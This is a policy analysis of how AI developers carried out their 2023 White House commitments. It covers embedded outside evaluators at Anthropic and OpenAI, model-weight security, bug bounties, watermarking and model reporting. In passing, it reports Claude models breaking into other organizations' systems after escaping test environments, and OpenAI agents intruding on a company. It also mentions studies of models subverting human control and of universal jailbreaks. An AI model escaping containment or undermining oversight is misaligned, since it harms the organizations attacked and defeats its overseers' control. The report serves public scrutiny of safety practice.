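In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought terms less generous than their pledges. A Reuters story, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cited two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position. It told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own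 conclusions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic planned lower tiers of access for other evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators would work on a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

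OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table gives the terms for four of the arrangements at the two companies. The details for Anthropic come from NDTV. Those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the long quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

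| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Close to that of risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval |
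| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; some unreleased models; approved employees | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | Control of its own report, but no results on internal-only models |

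METR will begin its work at OpenAI by studying misbehavior in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

This falls short of what Altman said. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must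 inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The blogger thezvi noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. If the pilot leads to something better, it would go some way toward meeting the pledge, but it is too early to say whether it will.

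OpenAI's firing of three employees in October makes employee access look more important. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that appeared as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the firings, Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and evaluators can't learn much from interviewing frightened employees.

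Anthropic's program has a different weakness, which is its first evaluator's financial ties to the company. The first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, which takes no payment, is much closer to that standard.

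### Why testing grew

The models' growing capabilities are probably the largest part of the explanation. In early 2023 testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, and a company could reasonably treat that risk as speculative. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems after getting out of test environments. A developer whose models have done this needs to know what they will do next, regardless of what it promised in 2023. Anthropic gives a similar reason, writing that more powerful models have required stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments.

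Testing also improves the product, as the companies said in the text of the promise. The Goodfire arrangement supports this, since OpenAI's engineers will use the findings to debug training runs. Reputation matters too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its data. At about the time OpenAI named its assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face incident and what the state's attorney general counted as dozens of others, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

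METR lists xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, among the developers that have given it access and free use of models. One case does not prove much, and the access may have been slight, but xAI's example shows that a developer can have reasons to work with an outside evaluator without having promised the White House anything.

The timing also suggests that the 2023 promise did not prompt the deeper reviews. A year after the signing, Transformer found weak implementation and rushed tests. The deeper reviews began in late 2025 and dealt with sabotage and with AI that speeds up AI research, neither of which the promise mentions. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it cited Amodei's September pledge and the White House accord signed later that month. OpenAI also cited the accord.

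The promise may still have had a smaller effect, because it gave companies and their critics a common list of dangers. Self-replication was on the list, so a reporter could ask Meta why it did not test for that and get an answer. There is no good evidence that Meta then changed its tests.

The September 2026 pledge is more likely to have produced additional effort, at least at Anthropic, where six METR employees had desks and internal access within five weeks. But McCandlish said that METR's study of the company's pace of research had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so Anthropic was already showing METR some of its most sensitive data a month before Amodei promised to let evaluators in.

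## Protecting model weights and paying for reports of flaws

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. In July 2023 the companies promised to guard their unreleased weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Both are security promises, but a company has much more to gain from keeping the first. It loses an asset it paid for if someone steals its weights, whereas most of the harm falls on other people if someone persuades its chatbot to help with a crime.

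### Why companies would guard weights anyway

When the White House announced the September signatures, it called model weights "the most essential part of an AI system". RAND (2024), a policy research organization, cited estimates that training, which produces the weights, cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copied the weights would have the trained model and pay only to run it.

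The companies therefore had a strong reason to protect their weights before anyone asked them to. They acknowledged this in the text the White House published in July, agreeing to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business".

The public has more to lose from stolen weights than the company does. If a terrorist group stole a model that could help it make a pathogen, the developer might lose few customers. RAND treats national security as a reason to protect weights, separate from the commercial one, and argues that AI companies have to consider attacks by nation-states. A company that counts only its own losses will probably spend much less than it would need to defend against those attacks. The 2023 promise doesn't require it to spend more, because the benchmark for detecting insider threats is the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade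 secrets.

The promise also excludes any model whose weights the company has released. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. The exclusion makes sense if the weights are treated as a trade secret, which the owner is free to give away, but is less reasonable as a public safety measure, because an open release gives the model to the same criminals and foreign intelligence services that might have tried to steal it. Open release also has benefits, since independent researchers can study the model directly. But for keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers, the decision to release matters at least as much as server security.

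RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model's weights, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. Neither seems to have involved a sophisticated break-in. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, to find out what protecting model weights would take. The study identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They include hacking, getting into a data center and recruiting an employee. Spending heavily to stop one kind of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another.

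RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
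| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat program, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

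Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, not its weights. At SL3, a company therefore keeps the weights in a few central places and lets staff reach them only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. It also watches for unusual activity by both employees and outsiders. At SL4, it stops relying on software alone, because a state attacker may know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

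The 2023 promise includes access limits, an insider-threat program and an "appropriately secure environment". The insider-threat program is the most demanding of these, since it first appears in RAND's scheme at SL3. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at only SL2. But "appropriately secure" could describe any of the five levels, depending on whom the company thinks it needs to keep out.

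The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some wanted companies to limit access to the weights to a few tens of people at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. A few believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. Companies are also least likely to adopt these measures out of self-interest, because their own research would slow while much of the benefit went to others. A promise that specified SL4 could have required real additional effort.

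In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Others have since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for that level. It calls for rules that data centers can update and that interfere with productivity as little as possible.

The lower levels may no longer offer the protection RAND expected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. RAND had associated large stocks of such flaws with states. If criminals get similar tools, a company at SL3 will face attacks that RAND expected only at SL4, although defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first.

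RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with another target for theft besides weights: the techniques that make models better, which a rival could use to train its own. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, so a company can't lock them up in one place as it can with weights. The 2023 promise does not mention these techniques, but companies have strong commercial reasons to protect them.

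### What the companies say they have done

By the end of 2024, only five signatories had published evidence on weight security that Wang and colleagues accepted. The table summarizes their findings on the three parts of the promise.

| Company | Secure storage and handling | Insider-threat program | Access only for staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-person controls and secure software practices, being introduced in 2023 | Yes | Access tools, but nothing specific to weights |
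| OpenAI | Secure research environments | No evidence | Internal service that controls access to weights |
| Microsoft | Security controls for models | No evidence | Access controls and logged requests |
| Google | No evidence for Gemini | No evidence | General access controls |
| Amazon | Practices for protecting weights in its cloud | No evidence | No evidence |

The scoring was generous to Google, which got its point for a general document on how it protects its production services, while Cohere got none for a similar statement that it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it. Microsoft's two points are based on a statement it prepared for a British government summit in 2023, so they do not reflect what it has added since.

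OpenAI also said, in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights stay under its control. This is a sensible precaution, but API access is also how OpenAI sells its models to businesses.

Anthropic has since given a much more detailed account. In May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, it activated a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorize access to the weights, and staff computers can run only approved programs. Anthropic also introduced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because frontier models take up terabytes, these limits would force a thief to copy the weights slowly or risk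 setting off an alarm.

Anthropic designed these measures against non-state attackers and wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". SL3 covers similar attackers, but that doesn't mean Anthropic meets every SL3 requirement. Anthropic runs its models in Amazon and Google data centers, so the security of its weights depends partly on those companies' staff.

Anthropic introduced the controls under its own safety framework, which requires stronger security as models become more dangerous. The White House promise has no such rule, so the framework better explains the timing. The promise may have encouraged companies to write such frameworks, but Anthropic also had trade secrets to protect.

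Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. None of the four evaluator arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI set up in late 2026 has weight security as its stated subject, and even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes model architecture. Outsiders therefore know which controls Anthropic claims to have, but they cannot tell whether those controls would stop a capable thief.

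Giving more people access also creates new risks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) reported that the administration's voluntary testing framework would probably include rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property for officials who see models before release. The companies' 2023 promise did not cover how a government might handle their secrets.

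### Why eleven companies scored zero

Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight promises, 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. This seems odd, because companies say they prioritize weight security and have good commercial reasons to protect their weights.

The makeup of the group of eleven companies explains much of the puzzle. Two of them, Palantir and Scale AI, mainly build systems around AI and were judged on those systems. Wang and colleagues thought a promise to protect weights seemed inappropriate for companies that largely don't develop models.

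Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI, another six companies, had flagship models whose weights outsiders could download, sometimes only for noncommercial use. The promise no longer covered those weights once the companies had released them. This only partly excuses the companies, because each model was once unreleased and they may have had others they kept private. Microsoft also let researchers download Phi-4, the model chosen as its flagship, yet it earned two points by describing how it protected its AI technology in general.

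Of the six, IBM and Nvidia sold services for protecting AI systems, and Salesforce sold insider-threat detection, but none of the three clearly said that it used these measures on its own models. Meta said it intended to set up insider-threat detection but gave no evidence that it had done so.

The remaining three companies that scored zero, Adobe, Apple and Inflection, kept their flagship weights private, so their scores are the hardest to explain by a poor fit between the promise and the company. Apple had published an account of Private Cloud Compute, the system that processes some of its users' AI requests, but it covered users' privacy, not the security of the weights. Inflection said it restricted access to data and code but didn't mention weights. The researchers found nothing relevant from Adobe.

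Secrecy may explain some of them, but Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had earned each of the three points. A company can say that it has an insider-threat program without telling a thief how to avoid detection, so the need to withhold some details is a poor reason to publish nothing.

These scores cannot show whether any of the eleven companies neglected to protect its weights. An independent auditor could inspect a company's defenses in confidence and publish only the RAND level the company had reached. This would give the public some evidence about the company's security without revealing details that would help attackers.

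### Bounties that left out the model

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for a low score on the promise about outside reports of flaws, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it. Yet Wang and colleagues found an average score of 34.4% on this promise, and eight companies scored zero: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The average is this low partly because the researchers gave separate points for starting a bounty and for extending an existing one. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, while Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta got one. If doing either earned full credit, all eight companies would receive it and the average would rise to 50%.

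Several of the companies that scored zero had programs that nearly qualified. Apple had extended its bounty program to Private Cloud Compute but not to its AI models. Salesforce had linked its bounty program to AI-powered cyber threats but had not said that its own AI systems were eligible. Cohere ran an invitation-only program but had published little about it. Scale AI had offered prizes for its benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but these did not reward people for finding unsafe behavior.

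A company could also satisfy the promise with a bounty that excluded the flaws that matter most for safety. In July 2024 Transformer reported that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks and cases where a model helped with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said that even a program with many such exclusions arguably complied. The text mentions "unsafe behaviors" only as an example of what new bounties, contests or prizes should uncover. A company could instead add its chatbot to an existing program and keep the old rules about which flaws earn money.

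It can be hard to establish even what a program covers, and sources disagree about OpenAI's bounty program, which began in April 2023, three months before the company signed the commitments. Transformer reported that, as of July 2024, the program excluded issues with OpenAI's models, and treated this as a breach of the promise. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, partly for expanding the program to include model issues, and cited a 2023 document as evidence. If Transformer was right, that document can't justify the credit for that expansion.

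Companies had a practical reason to leave jailbreaks out of their bounty programs. Bounties work best for flaws that an outsider can demonstrate and an engineer can fix, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and blocking one wording may leave many others that work. A company that paid for every successful prompt could spend a lot of money on reports that taught it little. It could instead pay only for methods that get past safeguards on many dangerous questions, which would be rarer and more useful to know about.

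The exclusions also suited the companies' interests. A company can lose contracts and face lawsuits over a bug that exposes customers' data, so it benefits from paying someone to find the bug first. When a model helps someone misuse it, the harm falls mostly on outsiders, though the company's reputation can suffer too. Evidence from 2024 suggests that companies were more willing to pay for reports of bugs that expose data than for reports of flaws that allow misuse.

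### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who look for flaws without an invitation may also worry about being sued. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what someone testing for jailbreaks has to do. Security researchers have long asked for a "safe harbor", a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and report what they find.

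Wang and colleagues report that when Longpre and colleagues examined AI companies' policies in 2024, they found the rules on bounties and the protections for independent research unclear and uneven, and argued that fear of legal reprisal was discouraging people from reporting flaws. This fear is hard to measure, because a researcher who decides not to test a model usually leaves no record. But it is a plausible deterrent, especially for someone without a university or employer to pay for a lawyer.

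The 2023 promise doesn't cover legal protection, so a company could offer a large reward and keep its right to sue people who broke its rules. Some companies went further than the promise required. Microsoft applied an existing safe harbor policy to its bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant. Cohere explicitly allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API, although it scored zero for bounties. Cohere's permission might be more useful than a bounty to an academic who wants to publish a result and doesn't need the money.

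### How the programs widened

Since 2024, at least two companies have moved toward paying for reports of the kinds of flaws that the early programs excluded. That year Anthropic added an initiative to its bounty program for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of requests. Its report on the ASL-3 safeguards lists a bug bounty program alongside automated filters and monitoring, so the company was using outsiders to test defenses it had already decided to build. The program, as described in 2024, was open only to invited researchers.

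The change at Meta looks larger. In 2024 its bounty excluded jailbreaks and misuse, according to Transformer. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was citing the bounties' coverage of "catastrophic risk factors" as one of Meta's two main signs of progress. That wording does not show how much Meta pays, or whether a jailbreak that enabled a less serious crime would qualify.

The White House promise can't explain much of this widening, because it arguably allowed the narrower programs too. Anthropic had a more immediate reason to reward reports of universal jailbreaks, since its safeguards against weapons misuse would be of little use if a single method could get around them.

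## Watermarks and origin labels for AI-made content

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories lowest on protecting model weights and highest on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92.2%. That average includes eight companies that had nothing to mark. Most of the others had adopted some kind of label for images or audio by the end of 2024. The promise did not cover text. OpenAI had a working text watermark at about the time it signed, but it released one only in October 2026, to comply with a European law.

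### Hidden signals and signed labels

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In an image, it is a set of small pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can find. In text, it is a pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a likelihood and then picking one at random, weighted by likelihood. OpenAI explains that its system prepares several adjusted sets of these likelihoods, which average out to the model's own. A secret key determines which set the model uses at each step. Over a long passage, the word choices match the key's pattern more often than they would by chance, and a detector with the same key can check for this. Short answers, math and code carry little signal because they leave the model little choice of words.

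An origin label is signed data attached to a file. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA label records which tool made or edited the file and when, and a cryptographic signature makes that record hard to fake.

Labels are easy to lose, often by accident. Taking a screenshot removes them, and converting a file or uploading it to a website can remove them too, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but carries much less information. Heavy cropping or compression can destroy a watermark in an image, and translation or thorough rewriting can destroy one in text. Because each technique has limits, OpenAI has used both on its images since May 2026.

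A mark shows that a particular company's tool probably processed the content, but not how much the tool contributed or whether a picture is truthful. A missing mark proves very little, since a forger can use a model that adds none. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concluded that a realistic aim was to identify most content from popular models, and that watermarks would be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

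### Before and after the promise

The companies promised to develop marks for audio and images and a tool to check those marks, and to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

Such a framework already existed. Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the C2PA in 2021, so for them this part of the promise described existing practice. Google launched SynthID, its watermark for AI-made images, in August 2023. It had signed only a month earlier, so the work was presumably already well advanced when it signed. Google later extended SynthID to text, audio and video, according to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026).

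By its own account, OpenAI started work on origin standards later, in 2024, when it began adding C2PA labels to DALL-E 3 images and joined the coalition's steering committee. These steps followed the promise, as one would expect if it had worked. But OpenAI also had other reasons to act, since 2024 was a year of major elections and the European Union was completing its AI Act.

The table shows how OpenAI's marks developed for three kinds of content.

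| Content | In the 2023 promise? | By the end of 2024 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | C2PA labels; detector for selected testers | C2PA labels and SynthID watermarks; public checking tool |
| Audio | Yes, unless people can readily recognize it as AI-made | Watermark in Voice Engine, a voice model in limited preview | SynthID watermarks; public checking tool |
| Text | No | Watermark developed but not released | Watermark in ChatGPT in the EU, optional for API customers worldwide; detector for approved organizations |

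OpenAI announced watermarks for ChatGPT's audio on July 31, 2026, three years after the promise and two days before the EU's marking rules took effect. The law explains the timing better than the promise does. However, the promise exempted recognizable content, so ChatGPT's stock voices may not have needed watermarks in the meantime.

The public also waited for a checking tool. In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply to test its image detector. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), an early version recognized about 98% of DALL-E 3 images in internal tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. The company previewed a tool for everyone two years later. This delay did not breach the promise, which does not specify who must have access to the tool.

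### Where the 92.2% comes from

Wang and colleagues split the promise into four indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 64 points in total. The companies earned 59 (92.2%), but 33 of those points were given automatically to companies without audio or image models. Excluding the automatic points, the companies earned 26 of a possible 31, which is the 83.9% that the researchers report for the eight companies with such models.

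Of the five missing points, four were Apple's and one was Stability AI's. They were also the only two of the eight companies not on the C2PA's steering committee.

Even 83.9% is higher than the average for any other promise. The eight include some of the best-documented companies, but that doesn't fully explain the score, because the same eight earned only about 52% of the available points on the other seven promises. Image labels were probably easier because the companies could share a standard and few customers have a reason to mind invisible data in a picture.

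The score shows that companies had adopted marks, not that people see them. The indicators specify "robust" marks, but many of the companies relied on C2PA labels, which a screenshot removes.

### The Munich accord

A label on an image is of little use if the website showing the image has removed the label. The White House commitments covered content from the signatories' own AI systems and did not require platforms to keep or display other companies' labels. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-made election content. Its signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, which was not part of the White House commitments.

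The accord had eight pledges. Signatories would develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, and detect and respond to deceptive content. They would also cooperate with one another, publish their policies, consult civil society and educate voters.

A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, checked what the accord's signatories had reported. The companies had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website or answered the center. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the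 pledges in their reports.

Companies may have been more willing to answer Warner because he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had power over them. He also asked first, so some may have felt that one reply was enough. But the accord committed them to transparency, and many did not report.

Some answers lacked detail. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative without naming anything it had contributed.

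The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so its ratings measure the companies' reporting, much like Wang and colleagues' scores. The Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. Nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without the accord, so this finding doesn't show that the accord worked.

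### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

On August 4, 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but was not using it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about a year, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. A source told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". According to internal documents cited in the newsletter item *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*, the method was 99.9% effective, but only when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

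The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Some retellings overstated this last finding. DailyAI's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* warned that users would "quickly move" to another platform, but the survey respondents said only that they would use ChatGPT less.

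OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to its May 2024 post. It had put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier. Its text watermark held up against light paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text or having another AI model reword it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. The update does not mention losing customers, but the Journal reported that employees had wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and their "desire to attract and retain users".

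OpenAI's technical concerns were real, but they can't fully explain why it waited to watermark text, because it was already attaching C2PA labels to images while acknowledging that people could remove them. The risk of false accusations is a better reason to treat text differently, since a student wrongly accused of cheating can suffer serious harm. The surveys show that OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, but not how much it influenced the decision.

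Three months before OpenAI signed the White House promise, it had survey evidence that marking text could reduce use of its main product if rivals did not do the same. At least one company therefore had a business reason to be content with a list that covered only sound and images, though this does not show that OpenAI asked for text to be left out. Willison argued that a watermark puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals have none, and that cheats can switch to those rivals. A joint promise on text would have reduced both problems among the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

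### Text watermarks under European law

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-made content, including text, in a machine-readable form. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*. The United States has no federal equivalent, although several states have acted, as CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* noted. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-made content.

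Anthropic announced a text watermark in August and applied it worldwide to new Claude models. It uses a version of Google's SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Users objected, mostly because Claude could mark text they had written themselves and only asked it to edit or translate. The blog Daring Fireball objected on principle to any loss of clarity for the sake of a hidden mark.

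Anthropic's launch closely resembled the situation in OpenAI's survey, because for two months Claude had a text watermark and ChatGPT did not. Mynavi News reported that at least four paying users posted in the first two weeks that they had canceled over the watermark, and dozens more later made similar claims. *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant increase in cancellations. That suggests the survey overstated the risk, but it is early evidence from a company with an interest in playing the problem down. Cancellation figures also don't count people who kept their subscriptions but used Claude less.

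OpenAI followed on October 5 with a watermark called textGrain. The test results support some of OpenAI's earlier caution. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages, roughly 150 English words each, and in about 95% of 400-token passages. In another test, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%, as Desmarais reported in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. The detector's false-positive rate is 1%, so a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. For now, OpenAI lets only approved organizations use the detector.

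Desmarais also pointed out that the EU has set no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so it is unclear whether textGrain complies. In May, a study for the European Commission (2026) had called existing text-marking techniques "promising".

OpenAI released a text watermark that still had weaknesses the company had earlier cited as reasons not to release one. It says it did so to comply with the AI Act, and the limited rollout fits that explanation. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. API customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default.

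## Publishing what models can do and how they were tested

In the sixth promise of 2023, the signatories agreed to publish a report for every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the uses it does and doesn't suit. The report should also discuss societal risks such as bias, and give the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests.

Some companies already did much of this. Researchers had proposed the model card in 2019, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 four months before it signed. The promise made such reporting a recurring duty for all the signatories and listed the topics to cover.

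Missing evidence means more here than it does for the other promises, because a company can't keep a promise to publish in private.

### The test results most signatories left out

Wang and colleagues divided the promise into seven indicators. The table shows point totals from their detailed scores and separates the six Frontier Model Forum members from the other ten signatories.

| Published about the flagship model by the end of 2024 | Forum members (of 6) | Other signatories (of 10) | Total (of 16) |
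|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable uses | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Limitations | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Suitable uses | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Societal risks | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The companies earned 55 of 64 possible points (86%) on the first four rows and 17 of 48 (35%) on the last three. The disclosures in the first four rows describe a product to its buyers, and a list of forbidden uses also gives the company grounds to cut off anyone who ignores it. The disclosures in the last three rows can embarrass the company. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI earned no points on the last three rows, and only Anthropic earned all seven points.

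Forum members earned 67% of the points on risks and tests, while other signatories earned 17%. The gap was much smaller for how well they described their products (92% against 83%).

Part of that gap comes from what the researchers counted as a safety evaluation. Cohere's published tests for toxic and biased answers earned it the point for societal risks but nothing for safety evaluations, because they did not cover severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers of weaker models may have had few severe risks to test for, but that would not explain why nine signatories did not adequately discuss bias, which can affect a model of any size.

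Amazon and Apple came closer to keeping the promise, but neither published the results of its adversarial testing. Amazon reported that employees, outsiders and automated tools had all attacked its Nova models, and Apple described its red-teaming methods. Under the promise, companies may withhold safety findings about dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, but this exception does not cover the results of adversarial testing, which they also promised to publish. A company could presumably have published a failure rate without the prompts that caused the failures.

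Some individual scores are arguably too low or too high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Apple reported how its model handled adversarial prompts and how harmful human reviewers found its answers, yet they gave it no point for safety evaluations. Cohere got the point for limitations by listing the languages its model supports, which reveals little about the model's weaknesses. OpenAI published enough about its tests and risks to earn all three of the harder points, but missed two of the easier ones, on limitations and suitable uses. The overall pattern holds regardless, since ten of the sixteen companies would have no credited safety evaluation even if Apple had received the point.

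### An index that asks for much more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more ground than the White House promise. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have used it to score developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe them, the current ones follow a model through three stages:

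- 34 concern what went into the model, including the sources of its training data, the pay of data workers, computing power, energy and water.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its design, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 concern what happens afterward, including who uses the model, what the rules of use are and how the company handles incidents.

The White House did not ask companies to report anything about training data, energy or the number of users, so a company could keep its sixth promise in full and still score badly. Some indicators overlap with the promise. These measure whether a developer evaluated its model's risks before release, disclosed the results at release, and published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

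The index is also not fully independent of the scores above. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, and the index inspired the method Wang and colleagues used. Any agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

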